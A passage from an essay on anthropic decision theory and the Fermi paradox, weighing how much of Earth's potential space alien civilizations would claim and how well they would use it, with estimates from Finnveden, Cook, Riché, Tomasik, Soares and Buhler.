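Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents can make. Identical agents have one automatically. Other agents can have one if they share a belief about their choices that comes true whenever they both hold it, such as "We will both choose the same thing." The belief "We will choose opposite things" can't work this way for identical agents, because they will reason from it in the same way and make the same choice.

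Not everyone accepts that linked choices should count. Causal decision theory considers only what your choice causes, and buying a coupon in one room doesn't cause anyone to buy one in the other. Evidential decision theory considers everything your choice is evidence for, including what your copies do. Armstrong points out that an evidential decision theorist who uses SSA generally acts the same way as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA. So you can take copies into account through either probabilities or decisions, but doing both would count them twice.

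For total consequentialists, ADT and SIA always agree on the relative value of actions, as Finnveden explains in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*. One example compares a universe with one civilization per 10²⁰ stars to one with one civilization per 10³⁰ stars. The more crowded universe has ten billion times as many copies of us. If both are equally likely to begin with, a total consequentialist should act as if the crowded one is almost certainly real, whether or not they believe it is.

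Armstrong commented on Finnveden's post that the agreement doesn't hold for some theories about where life can arise. Suppose one theory is that only Earth has life, and is certain to have it, while another is that every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favors the Earth-only theory by two to one, because that theory makes life on Earth twice as likely. But under ADT, a total consequentialist also counts agents who reason like us and evolved in different circumstances. There are vastly more of these agents if half of all planets have life, so the second theory gets much more weight. In cases like this, a total consequentialist using ADT therefore favors crowded worlds more than SIA does.

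### "Pretty rare but not extremely rare"

Tomasik's 2015 section starts from a friend's advice to think of yourself as all of your copies at once. If you want to influence the far future, you then weight each possible world by its ordinary probability times the amount of space that civilizations containing your copies will colonize.

In a nearly empty universe, if civilizations were twice as common, your copies would colonize twice as much space. But once civilizations are common enough to fill most of the available space, adding more only divides it into smaller territories. Tomasik compares this to an ecosystem at carrying capacity, where having more offspring no longer increases the population.

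Suppose there is a 60% chance that civilizations are so rare that they fill only a millionth of space, a 30% chance that there are just enough to fill it, and a 10% chance that there are a thousand times that many. Assume also that your copies make up the same fraction of civilizations in each case. The nearly empty universe gets almost no weight, despite being the most likely. The other two are weighted in proportion to their probabilities, so the universe with just enough civilizations gets 75% of the weight and the crowded one gets 25%.

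Tomasik thinks that rarer civilizations are more plausible before we take copies into account, and therefore favors acting as if civilizations are only about common enough to fill space. In Tomasik's words, we should act as if Earth is "pretty rare but not extremely rare". This means acting as if Earth is rare within the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light years across that includes ours, but similar planets exist not far beyond the region we can expect to colonize. Without the links between copies, the same reasoning would favor a far emptier universe.

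Finnveden's simulation gives a similar result. In the more crowded half of the estimates, Earth gets at most 0.5% of the reachable universe. The average across all estimates is 5%, so at least 95% of the space we can expect to get comes from the emptier half. A commenter on the post argued that even if the estimates are roughly right, much of our expected impact could come from scenarios where we hardly overlap with aliens.

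The same approach changes Tomasik's earlier conclusion about doom. If most civilizations die before they colonize anything, each copy has a small chance of affecting the far future, but there are many more copies, so their combined long-term influence may be about the same. Helping people and animals alive today, however, becomes more valuable relative to long-term work, because that help would be repeated on every doomed planet that contains a copy.

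It also matters whether aliens who don't exist yet would eventually take our place. Tomasik considers a universe where new civilizations can keep appearing for 10 trillion years, about a thousand times as long as they have been possible so far. If one appears in our region every 10 billion years, there are about a thousand times as many copies of us at this early date as if one appears every 10 trillion years. This suggests we should act as if another civilization would eventually take our place. But Tomasik wouldn't put the probability above about 70%, given how much could be wrong with the model.

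We have two more reasons to doubt that latecomers would fill our space. As space expands, each new civilization can reach fewer galaxies, so any that appear may leave most of our space empty. And according to a molecular biologist's blog post that Tomasik cites, about 90% of the stars that will ever exist have already formed. If so, new civilizations will have far fewer opportunities to arise than the example assumes.

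### Cook's decision-worthiness

In a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook calculates how much weight each possible world should get in our decisions, and calls this weight the world's "decision-worthiness". For a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, it is the product of three quantities: the world's starting probability, the expected number of copies of us in civilizations that go on to expand, and the volume of space each of those civilizations would get.

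Cook assumes that our influence is proportional to that volume. This requires that present choices can have effects that last billions of years, and Cook suggests that the values of an artificial general intelligence might be locked in for that long. If the effects of our actions fade before expansion begins, our copies in civilizations that never expand matter just as much as those in civilizations that do.

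The possibility that we are alone in the observable universe gets a weight of 0.2% under each of Cook's three sets of starting assumptions. But the worlds that get the most weight have only around 40 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the reachable universe.

Cook uses two simulated worlds to illustrate the difference between what to believe and what to act on. The one that best fits our observations has about 7,000 expanding civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, and a civilization from Earth would get around 0.1% of the space it could ever affect. The other, an example of a world with high decision-worthiness, has about 150, and Earth's civilization would get 31%. Giving more weight to worlds where we have more influence favors emptier ones, but this one still contains many other civilizations.

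The possibility of war could change that. Cook considers a case where expanding civilizations fight over all the space they can reach and the losers get nothing. These wars waste resources, which makes crowded worlds less valuable to influence. If such a war is very likely, even a total utilitarian should act as if no one else is out there.

### How much would others take?

In 2025, Riché used Finnveden's and Cook's models to estimate how much of Earth's share other civilizations would take if Earth never produced an expanding civilization. The estimate depends heavily on whether our copies count.

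| What counts | Finnveden's model | Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Only our direct effects | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| The effects of exact copies too | 64% | 84% |

According to Riché, the claim that others would take our space is mostly wrong if only direct effects count, and mostly right if exact copies count too. The 84% is approximate because Riché got it by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. The figures in the first row are upper limits that Riché derived from the probability of at least three expanding civilizations per reachable universe.

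The gap between 1% and 50% comes from the models' starting assumptions. Finnveden's are deliberately pessimistic about how often life starts, while Cook's middle set has a median of about one civilization per observable universe. If only direct effects count, little can correct a starting guess that is too low, since the Fermi observation only rules out civilizations being very common.

Counting copies changes this because the number of copies varies so much between possible worlds. That variation outweighs most disagreements about starting probabilities, so both models favor worlds where aliens would take much of our space. The choice of decision theory can therefore matter more than anything astronomers are likely to discover soon.

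Riché also used Cook's model to estimate the figure with worlds weighted only by the number of copies, as under SIA, and got 90%. Giving extra weight to worlds where each copy gets more space lowers it to 84%. So once we count copies, our greater influence in emptier worlds makes only a small difference.

The row for direct effects applies to someone who rejects both SIA and linked choices. It doesn't apply to a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA, because SIA already makes crowded worlds more probable.

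### How strong are the links?

Exact copies of us exist only if the universe is enormous. Cook cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that the nearest identical copy of you is about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters away. Current observations suggest that the universe is flat or nearly flat, and therefore either very large or infinite, but they don't show that it is large enough to contain exact copies. Riché adds that a finite universe might contain none at all if its initial conditions could vary continuously, in which case the argument would depend on people who are similar, but not identical, to us.

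Armstrong shows that agents can be linked without being identical. Suppose two people can buy the coupon from the coin-toss example, and each has a 50% chance of valuing it at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because they like the color. They can count on making the same choice if the price is below about 67p or above about 72p, but between those prices they might choose differently. Armstrong doesn't work out cases where a link is likely but not certain, because agents who differ may also have to negotiate over who gains more. Armstrong also doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory, only that agents who follow it can achieve certain gains.

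In the example with ten copies, the wager would mostly hold if the links were weak. If each of the other nine counted for only a tenth as much, the rare-Earth world would still provide about 85% of the expected benefit of preventing extinction. But when a crowded world has ten billion times as many similar agents, even links worth a millionth as much can multiply its weight by about 10,000. In a vast universe, whether links count at all matters more than how strong they are. Riché expects the 64% and 84% figures to rise if similar agents count as well as exact copies, because some similar agents live in worlds too crowded for anyone to see an empty sky.

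Riché also argues that people who are unsure about decision theory should usually act as if copies count, because our choices have far greater effects if copies do count. Riché acknowledges that this argument isn't fully rigorous. Like the original wager, it makes the answer depend entirely on the theory with the largest stakes. Someone who distrusts this reasoning could instead weight each theory's answer by their confidence in it. If they were equally confident in both, other civilizations would take at most about a third of our share in Finnveden's model and at most about two-thirds in Cook's, so the rare-Earth argument would still matter a good deal.

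A committed causal decision theorist who also rejects SIA can keep the wager in full.

### Infinite universes

SIA breaks down if the expected number of observers is infinite, because it compares worlds by how many observers they contain. Armstrong says ADT can still work if there is a limit to how good or bad outcomes can be, or if the agent has a finite number of options. But in an infinite universe, the sum of value may be infinite whatever anyone does, which would make every action equally good to a total consequentialist.

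Finnveden and Cook avoid this by considering a very large but finite region. Tomasik suggests that if everything possible happens somewhere, we should understand the probability of a rare-Earth world as the fraction of places where Earth-like planets are rare. Either approach lets us compare how densely copies occur in different worlds, and the argument against the wager still works.

Ethics may not be a matter of adding up value this way. Cook notes that some solutions to the problem of infinite value work more like averaging than maximizing a total, which would favor rare-Earth worlds. *A Stranger Priority?* (Carlsmith, 2022), an Oxford philosophy thesis, argues that infinities "puncture the dream of a simple, bullet-biting utilitarianism" and also challenge common arguments for longtermism. This is a problem for the argument from linked copies, but it doesn't support the original wager,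 which also relies on adding up value and comparing totals.

### Other ethical views

An average utilitarian wants the highest average wellbeing, however many beings there are. For someone with this view, Cook puts the weight on being alone in the observable universe at 70%, 89% or 94%, depending on the starting assumptions. Civilizations that contain our copies can change the average a lot only if expanding civilizations are rare, because otherwise other civilizations supply most of the population.

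So the wager largely survives on this view, but it is less secure than it appears from the numbers. As with SSA, the result could reverse if we were certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Cook also finds that if trade with aliens would be valuable enough, average utilitarians should act as if aliens exist, since trade would let us influence how aliens use their resources.

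A bigger difficulty is deciding whom to include in the average. Armstrong shows this by adding to the coin-toss example a large outside population whose size doesn't depend on the coin. One extra person then barely changes the size of the whole population, so the average gain is nearly proportional to the total gain, and the highest price worth paying rises from 50p to almost 67p. Similarly, if the average includes enough beings whose existence doesn't depend on how common expanding civilizations are, an average utilitarian should act almost like a total utilitarian and no longer give the rare-Earth world extra weight.

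The wager has little force on a person-affecting view, which holds that what matters is how our actions affect particular people, and that creating new happy people is not a benefit in itself. Filling empty galaxies with happy people would then achieve little, because nobody would miss out if we left them empty. Preventing extinction would still protect everyone alive today, but that reason applies equally whether or not Earth is alone. If linked choices count, it even favors focusing on crowded worlds, because they have more Earths with people to protect.

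Diminishing returns to resources could strengthen or weaken the wager, but diminishing returns within each civilization weaken it. Suppose that the value a civilization creates grows with the square root of the number of galaxies it has. A civilization with 100 galaxies then creates 10 units of value, and one with 10 galaxies creates about 3.2. For a single Earth, the rare-Earth world offers only about three times as much value as the crowded one, rather than the ten times it would offer if value grew in proportion to galaxies. If we count copies, ten small civilizations create about 32 units, more than three times as much as one large civilization.

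The opposite happens if the returns depend on how much value already exists anywhere. Intelligent life is then most precious when it is rare. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Anybody out there* (2016) expresses this intuition: if civilizations are all around us, our extinction would be only "a sad footnote", but if we are alone, we are immensely important. On this view, one more good galaxy adds little in a crowded universe, and having many copies can't fully make up for that, so a large part of the wager still holds. But the view also implies that a person's suffering or happiness matters less if there are enough other people far away, which is hard to accept.

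### Doubts about anthropic reasoning

The best-known objection to SIA is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a universe with a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the larger universe about a trillion times as likely. Most people find this absurd. Carlsmith argues that SIA is still better than SSA and that we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion.

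This kind of reasoning can lead to very strong claims. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies it to the idea that life can spread from one star system to another. A universe where this happens would have a billion times as many civilizations, so we probably live in such a universe. The rarity of life's origin is therefore no longer a good reason to think Earth is alone.

Armstrong thinks that the usual reasons for assigning probabilities stop working in these situations. If we repeat the coin-toss experiment many times, half of the tosses land tails, but two-thirds of the people created are in a tails world. Both figures are correct, but one counts tosses and the other counts people. *Anthropics and Fermi* makes the same point about alien life, arguing that there is no well-defined probability of intelligent life in the universe. It proposes scoring each observer on the accuracy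 of their estimate. Maximizing the average score gives estimates like those of SSA, while maximizing the total gives estimates like those of SIA.

Someone who finds all of this too strange could ignore copies and use only ordinary probabilities. They would hardly need the wager, because Sandberg and colleagues' estimate would already imply that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

Rejecting SIA is not enough to justify acting as if Earth is alone. A total consequentialist who thinks that the presumptuous philosopher is wrong about physics, and that Earth is probably alone, still has to decide whether the choices of identical people elsewhere count. If they do, the consequentialist should act much as the philosopher would.

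## Would aliens use space as well as Earth's descendants would?

Other civilizations might take most of the space we left unused, but whether that would make up for our absence depends on what they did with it. In Finnveden's formula, our expansion adds *v* − *q* × *a* per unit of space, where *v* is the value we would produce per unit, *q* is the share of the space that aliens would otherwise take, and *a* is the value they would produce per unit. Finnveden estimates *q* at 0.64, so our expansion adds 36% of *v* if aliens do as well as we would, 68% if they do half as well, and all of *v* if they produce nothing of value.

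The possible range is also wider for *a* than for *q*. The displaced share, *q*, must lie between zero and one, but aliens could fill their galaxies with misery or do far better than us. If they produced more than about 1.6 times as much value per unit as we would, the long-run future would be better if we left the space to them.

Riché, in the series *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, calls the idea that *a* is close to *v* the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis.

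Both *v* and *a* are averages that include the chance of failure, so comparing a flourishing human future with a typical alien one would overstate *v* relative to *a*. Suppose a successful human civilization would produce 10 units per galaxy, but we have a 50% chance of keeping control of our AI, and a misaligned AI would produce nothing. Then *v* is 5. If successful aliens would produce 7.5 units and two-thirds of them succeed, *a* is also 5.

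### Why aliens might do about as well

If we knew nothing that set our civilization apart from others, the mediocrity principle says our best estimate would be that other civilizations produce as much value as ours. We do know a few things about ourselves, but Riché argues that we have very little idea how they affect what our descendants will do over billions of years. We would have to find that humanity is very unusual before we could move far from that estimate.

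Uncertainty about whether early values last shrinks the expected difference between us and aliens. Suppose every civilization is either kind or callous when it builds advanced AI, and that we are kind, as are half of the aliens. Where those early values last, kind civilizations produce 10 units of value per galaxy and callous ones produce 2. But they last in only 10% of cases, and in the rest, every civilization produces 6 units on average. We would then produce an average of 6.4 units per galaxy and aliens would produce 6, or 94% as much. If early values lasted in half of all cases, aliens would produce 75% as much as we would, and if they always lasted, 60%. The argument is therefore strong if values drift a lot, but much weaker if advanced AI locks them in.

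Riché's *The Convergent Path to the Stars* (2025) adds reasons to think that civilizations are fairly similar to begin with, though people often assume that alien values could be almost anything. Riché considers only the small groups of aliens with the most influence over what their civilization sends into space, since they matter most for this question. On Earth, such a group might be ten people in AI if power is concentrated, or ten thousand if it isn't.

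In Riché's account, these groups have won a long series of competitions, the first of which is between kinds of life. Our estimates of how readily life produces expanding civilizations span dozens of orders of magnitude, so the fastest kind probably beats the next fastest by a wide margin and takes most of the space. Riché expects the winner to be based on carbon and water, like us. Such life develops quickly only on certain planets, and on each of them one species comes to dominate, probably a social, land-dwelling one whose members learn well from each other. Regions, states and companies then compete for wealth and technology. Finally, individuals compete to influence the first superintelligent AIs, and the winners are likely to be ambitious and scientifically minded.

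Evolution and economics may narrow the range of values further. Animals that enjoy eating and suffer when injured tend to leave more descendants, so something like pleasure and pain may be common. Any society that builds large projects has to deal with members who benefit without contributing, which favors norms of fairness and punishment. Delegating work requires trust, which favors honesty. The post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact* argues more simply that humans value things like fun and learning because these helped our ancestors, and that they may have helped aliens' ancestors too.

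Later in the same series, Riché guesses that other civilizations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as ours would. Riché calls the guess speculative and gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.25 to 2 for the ratio.

*The Convergent Path to the Stars* is, by its own description, a shallow review, and it leaves out the arguments against similarity. The races constrain abilities more than values. Any species that gets into space must be good at cooperating, but could treat its equivalent of farm animals in many ways. The later races are modeled on Earth's history alone, so it isn't surprising that their winners resemble us.

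There is also a problem with using mediocrity and trying to improve our own future at the same time. Suppose that by working hard on alignment we could raise the expected value of our civilization from *V* to something higher. Should we assume that aliens are at *V*, or at the higher figure? Mediocrity alone doesn't settle it, because it tells us to treat aliens as similar to us without telling us which version of us to use. Riché's answer is that the hypothesis concerns how much value we should expect from a civilization given its ancestry, not how much anyone can change it. (Riché also excludes misaligned AIs, on the grounds that they don't come from the same distribution as evolved civilizations.)

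That distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If alignment work can have effects that last for billions of years, so can the traits that make a species good or bad at alignment, and species probably differ in those traits. A longtermist who thinks alignment work is worthwhile therefore can't also claim that we know nothing about how a civilization's early traits affect its future, and 95% to 99% looks too high for someone who holds that view of alignment work.

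### Kinder than average, or just closer to home

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) thinks humans are probably more empathetic than the average civilization. We seem much more empathetic than most animals on Earth, perhaps because we trade and care for our young for a long time, though Tomasik admits that some of this is probably true of any species that develops advanced technology. His other reason is that we tend to agree with the morals of the society we grew up in, so a random alien society will usually seem worse to us.

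Our descendants might create more of what we most value than aliens would, but they might also cause more suffering, because they would tend to create minds like their own. They might simulate nature for its beauty, run experiments on simulated animals or keep simulated pets. Tomasik thinks these minds are more likely to be sentient than the ones a random alien civilization would simulate.

People who agree about what our descendants and aliens would do with space could still disagree about who should have it, if they weigh happiness and suffering differently. Suppose our descendants would create 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering in each galaxy, while aliens would create 2 of happiness and 1 of suffering. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would score our descendants at 7 and the aliens at 1. Someone who counts only suffering would score our descendants at −3 and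 the aliens at −1, and would prefer the aliens.

### Soares's estimates

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published guesses about alien futures, warning that they were rough and might change. If humanity somehow never built superintelligent AI, Soares guesses there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20% chance that we keep control of our part of the universe. He also guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Some species might be smarter than us or better coordinated when they reach our level of technology, and a species that lived like a hive might not need to rush.

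Soares puts the probability that many advanced alien species are sentient at only 25% to 33%. This estimate assumes that the reasoning behind it contains no huge mistake, and Soares thinks there is about a one in four chance that it does. Soares thinks consciousness is probably an accident of our evolutionary history, and that a species could become very good at getting what it wants without it. To show that this is possible in principle, Soares imagines a machine that takes random actions and resets time whenever the result isn't a universe full of paperclips. The machine would overcome every obstacle to making paperclips without thinking or feeling anything.

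Tomasik disagrees and thinks it moderately likely that most intelligent civilizations are conscious. Consciousness seems useful for planning and modeling oneself, and different animals on Earth may have evolved it separately. Tomasik grants that this view might only reflect a failure to imagine other ways of being intelligent.

For someone who values only happiness, this disagreement could matter more than anything else in the comparison. If aliens have a 30% chance of being sentient, and non-sentient aliens would never create anyone who could be happy, then *a* is about 30% of *v* even if sentient aliens do just as well as we would. Soares doesn't go that far. On reflection, humans might strongly prefer a universe of evolved creatures with rich cultures to an empty one, even if none of the creatures felt anything.

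Suppose we picked an evolved alien species at random and gave it what it would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Soares thinks this would be far better than an empty universe. Soares expects terrible outcomes to be rare and gives about a 0% chance to the worst kind, in which something deliberately makes the universe as bad as possible by our standards. But Soares suspects, without much confidence, that the alien future would be orders of magnitude less valuable than one run by humans without superintelligent AI. That human future would in turn be far less valuable than one in which humans had superintelligent AI that did what they wanted.

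The gap is so large because Soares thinks a good future has to satisfy many separate demands at once. Another species might share some of our values and still miss the combination that makes a future good.

However, Soares is pessimistic about our chances of aligning AI, which narrows our expected advantage over aliens. If failures are worth nothing, two-thirds of alien species succeed, and each alien success is worth half as much as ours, then aliens produce more value on average whenever our own chance of success is below 33%. If each alien success is worth only a hundredth as much as ours, that threshold falls to about 0.7%. Whether Soares's guesses favor humans therefore depends heavily on how much more valuable a successful human future would be than a successful alien one, which is the guess with the least evidence behind it.

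### Which values spread

Expanding civilizations might not be typical of civilizations in general. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, Jim Buhler (2023) argues that values that encourage expansion will be overrepresented among the civilizations that control the most space. This could happen because the groups most eager to expand end up with the most resources within their civilization, and because the civilizations most eager to expand get the most territory. Unless values get locked in early, Buhler expects competition within civilizations to have a much larger effect, because it leaves much more room for selection.

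Buhler thinks that concern for suffering is one of the values likely to lose out. For example, if rapid expansion were expected to cause one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness, a group that wants to create happiness and prevent suffering would have a reason to slow down and take precautions, while a group that wants happiness and doesn't mind suffering at all could leave at once. Buhler has since said that this holds only if all else is equal, and that other considerations, including some that nobody has thought of, could support the opposite conclusion.

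Strong selection of this kind would support Riché's view that *a* and *v* are similar, because aliens who expand would care little about suffering, and so would our descendants if they expanded under the same pressure. The two would differ greatly only if one side escaped the pressure and the other didn't, which depends partly on whether competition would change our AI's values.

This selection may be weak. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that people who want to fill space with happy lives could expand almost as fast as people who want only to expand, because they can claim the territory first and pursue their other goals later. A small loss of speed would hardly matter. If two civilizations start ten light years apart and one is slower by one part in a trillion, it falls only a hundredth of a light year behind over ten billion light years.

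Buhler replies that people who care about suffering can't postpone everything. If the software that runs the expansion can suffer, or if two civilizations are about to fight, precautions taken afterwards come too late.

Commenters on Buhler's posts raised further doubts. One thought that selection among civilizations was extremely weak and that selection within them was fairly weak, since it requires many groups to compete for a long time. The same commenter added that the people now trying to control artificial general intelligence seem somewhat more expansionist than average, but not drastically so. Another pointed out that if ships can travel at close to the speed of light, even mildly expansionist civilizations will spread about as fast as extreme ones. A third noted that selection pressure acts mainly on colonists at the frontier, while in the very long run most of the population will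 live in the interior.

Selection also doesn't always make things alike, since evolution has produced an enormous variety of species under similar pressures. But a single trait is easier to predict than a whole animal. Someone who saw only a photograph of a rainforest couldn't guess which species live there, but could safely guess that most of them care little about strangers. Buhler needs to predict only a single trait. Still, it's hard to deny that willingness to expand will spread, but much less clear that it will push out concern for suffering, because that depends on how much of a disadvantage the precautions would be.

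The physicist David Deutsch, whose work a commenter brought into the debate, is more hopeful. He argues that a society can keep creating knowledge only if it values tolerance, truth and openness to criticism. A dogmatic society can't correct its mistakes, so they build up until it fails to learn what it needs. If so, the civilizations that spread furthest would be open ones that make moral as well as scientific progress, and Deutsch expects any aliens we met to be morally better than us.

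Deutsch may be right about how civilizations reach the stars, but a civilization that already knows everything it needs to expand could become dogmatic without losing any territory. Openness within a society also doesn't guarantee kindness to outsiders. A commenter on one of Buhler's posts observed that Western countries had science and logic while they were conquering other peoples, and that the treatment of farmed animals seems to have worsened with factory farming. If Deutsch is right anyway, aliens and our descendants would again be similar, this time because both would have become better.

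### Does it matter whether there are moral truths?

Some people hope that any sufficiently intelligent civilization will discover what is really good and do it. If so, aliens would use space about as well as we would, whatever they were like at first.

In *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (2023), Buhler lists seven conditions for a civilization to find the moral truth and keep acting on it. There must be a moral truth, and it must be possible to find and recognize it. The civilization must then find something it takes to be the moral truth, accept it even if it is very counterintuitive, be right about it, act on it correctly and never drift away from it. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all seven would be about 21%. Tomasik is also doubtful, and points out that many brilliant people know how much farm animals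 suffer and eat meat anyway.

The writer Wei Dai replied that a civilization may be unable to become truly powerful unless it can do philosophy and is motivated by the results. Philosophy gave us logic and science, and the same ability might also lead to moral truths. Buhler had not seriously considered this before and took it as some evidence that powerful civilizations would meet the last five conditions. But the first two don't depend on capability. Another commenter thought Buhler's conditions were too strict. Humans don't follow the moral truth perfectly, but moral facts may still influence them in ways that matter, and the same could be true of aliens.

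If there is a moral truth that civilizations mostly fail to find, we have no obvious reason to think our values are closer to it than aliens' values are. Humans consider human morality better than the alternatives, but aliens presumably think the same of theirs. Someone who believes this should treat our values as typical and be reluctant to prefer our descendants over aliens.

If there is no moral truth to find, that symmetry matters much less. We can judge alien futures only by values we hold or would hold on reflection, and our descendants are more likely to share them. Soares argues that judging by our own values needn't involve favoritism toward humans. A person can care about every sentient being, including aliens who don't care about us in return, and want the future to belong to those who feel the same way. Our descendants may be more likely to feel that way because the value already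 exists in us.

How far this favors our descendants depends on how complicated our values are. Someone who wants only lots of happiness and little suffering could be satisfied by many kinds of aliens, as long as they were sentient and wanted the same for themselves and others. Someone who also values humor, friendship, curiosity and fairness, in the right balance, has far more to lose if evolution took a different path elsewhere. Riché estimates that aliens and our descendants would use space about equally well, while Soares estimates a difference of orders of magnitude. Much of that disagreement comes from how complicated they take our values to be, which astronomers can't settle.

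### What could narrow the range

Research could still settle some smaller questions. *The Convergent Path to the Stars* lists many we would need to answer, such as which beings are conscious, how a species' evolutionary history shapes its morals, and whether values stay stable over very long periods. Biologists can study the first two on Earth. If distantly related animals evolved feelings or concern for strangers independently, aliens are more likely to have them too. If both appeared only once, under unusual conditions, Soares's doubts about alien sentience look more reasonable.

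Historians could test whether selection for expansion is strong by checking whether societies that expanded quickly lost their concern for outsiders and kept losing it for centuries. That pattern would support Buhler's argument, but nobody seems to have measured the effect so far. It would also help to know how many routes lead to mature technology, which a commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compared to a mountain summit. If there are many paths, civilizations with strong moral objections to one can take another, but if the only path requires creating software that suffers, the civilizations that object most will never get there.

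Our own experience with advanced AI would be evidence too, though from a single case. If AI systems kept their makers' values through many generations of redesign, early differences between civilizations would be more likely to last, and the argument from uncertainty would be much weaker. Finding microbes on another planet would give us almost no evidence about *a*. Even a message from an alien civilization might mislead us, because the aliens who send messages may not be the ones who would settle our galaxies.

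## How much is lost if humanity dies out and others take the space?

If a pandemic killed everyone next year, the galaxies our descendants might have settled would still be there. If our copies count, Finnveden's and Cook's models both imply that aliens would eventually reach most of those galaxies. The long-run loss is therefore the difference between what we would have done with that space and what would happen there without us.

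### Where the formula comes from

In Finnveden's formula, *s* is the space Earth's civilization would claim, *p* its chance of surviving to claim it, *q* the displaced share, and *v* and *a* the value per unit of space under us and under aliens. If we survive, the space produces *s* × *v*, and if we don't, it produces *s* × *q* × *a*. The expected value of the whole space is then

*p* × *s* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *q* × *a*,

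which we can rearrange as

*s* × *q* × *a* + *s* × *p* × (*v* − *q* × *a*).

The first term is what aliens would produce there if Earth had no chance, and we can't change it. The second term is Finnveden's expression for the value of Earth's future.

Aliens reduce the gain from raising *p*, our chance of surviving, but not the gain from raising *v*, the value we produce per galaxy. Suppose we would claim 100 galaxies, produce 10 units of value in each, and have an 80% chance of surviving. Raising that chance to 81% adds 10 units if the galaxies would otherwise stay empty. If aliens would take 64% of them in our absence and use them as well as we would, it adds only 3.6 units. Making our descendants' galaxies 1% better adds 8 units in both cases, so in this example quality is the better aim if aliens would come, and survival is better if they wouldn't.

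The table shows how much of the value of preventing extinction remains after accounting for aliens. The first column uses Finnveden's estimate of *q*, and the second uses the 84% that Riché took from Cook's model.

| How well aliens use the space | *q* = 0.64 | *q* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| As well as we would (*a* = *v*) | 36% | 16% |
| Half as well (*a* = *v*/2) | 68% | 58% |
| They produce nothing of value (*a* = 0) | 100% | 100% |
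| They do as much harm as we would do good (*a* = −*v*) | 164% | 184% |

In the last row, survival matters more than it would in an empty universe, because our presence also keeps the space out of bad hands. All of these cases assume that our own future would be good. (People who expect any colonization to do more harm than good need a different comparison.)

The percentages are less certain than they look. Finnveden finds values of *q* from 30% to 95% plausible. If aliens do as well as we would, preventing extinction keeps 70% of its value at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end.

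### The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis

Riché's Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is the strong claim that hardly anything is lost. To measure how close this is to the truth, Riché divides the value of a future without an expanding civilization from Earth by the value of a future with one. A ratio of 1 would mean that our existence makes no difference to the value of the long-run future, and a ratio of 0 would mean that all of that value depends on us.

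Riché multiplies the 84% of our space that others would recover by 90%, a slightly cautious figure for how well they would use it, and gets about 75%. On this estimate, work against pandemics and nuclear war loses three quarters of its long-run value, while work on the values of our AI loses none.

The 90% figure is the least reliable one. At the low end of Riché's 80% interval, where aliens do a quarter as well as we would, preventing extinction would keep 79% of its value. At the high end, where they do twice as well, preventing extinction would have negative long-run value, because we would be taking space from civilizations that could use it better.

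Because the formula is linear in *a*, a total consequentialist needs only the average of *a*, but unlikely extremes can change the average a lot. If there is a 90% chance that aliens do 90% as well as we would and a 10% chance that they do five times as well, the average is 1.31, which makes preventing extinction slightly harmful in the long run when *q* is 0.84. A 10% chance that they fill their galaxies with misery could cancel this. Nobody knows enough about aliens to estimate either chance, so I'd treat the 75% as an illustration of what follows if aliens are much like us, which is roughly how Riché uses it.

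### A cut of less than tenfold

The hypothesis came up in a written debate in March 2025, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), where philosophers and forum users discussed whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the future in which we survive. MacAskill said that the possibility of replacement had long been one reason to favor improving the future, but asked whether it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by more than a factor of ten. Riché agreed that ten was about the limit on current estimates. A larger reduction would require new evidence that civilizations are much more common, for instance because they can arise around red dwarfs, or that another species on Earth would soon replace us.

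Most longtermist arguments still hold if the loss from human extinction is ten times smaller. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone, and argued that the difference between the second and third is much greater than the difference between the first and second. Suppose our survival would lead to a million billion future lives, which is tiny by the standards of this debate. If aliens would make up for three quarters of that, the loss from extinction would still be equivalent to 250 trillion lives, about 30,000 times as many as are alive today. Parfit's conclusion would fail only if aliens made up for almost all of the loss.

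Finnveden similarly argues that estimates of the size of the future differ by tens of orders of magnitude, so changing an estimate by a factor of a few should rarely change anyone's mind about whether the long run matters.

But that reply doesn't help with the choice between survival and quality. The size of the future is part of *s*, which multiplies the value of both, so the size cancels out of the comparison and the cut of three quarters remains.

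It also matters for choices that risk extinction to improve the future. Suppose a new technology carries a 10% risk of extinction but would make the future better if we survived. If nobody else would use our space, the future would have to be at least 11% better to justify the risk. If others would make up for 75% of the loss, a 3% improvement would be enough. But if the true figure is 25%, the threshold is about 8%, and anyone who took the risk for a 3% improvement can't undo the mistake. The uncertainty about *a* is a good reason not to use the formula this way, even before counting the people whose lives are at stake.

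### Another species on Earth

An engineered pandemic could kill every human and leave most other animals unharmed. If a species descended from those animals built an expanding civilization, it could claim much of the space we would have claimed. This kind of replacement could happen even if complex life is very rare beyond Earth. It doesn't depend on copies or anthropic reasoning, and it should concern a causal decision theorist as much as anyone.

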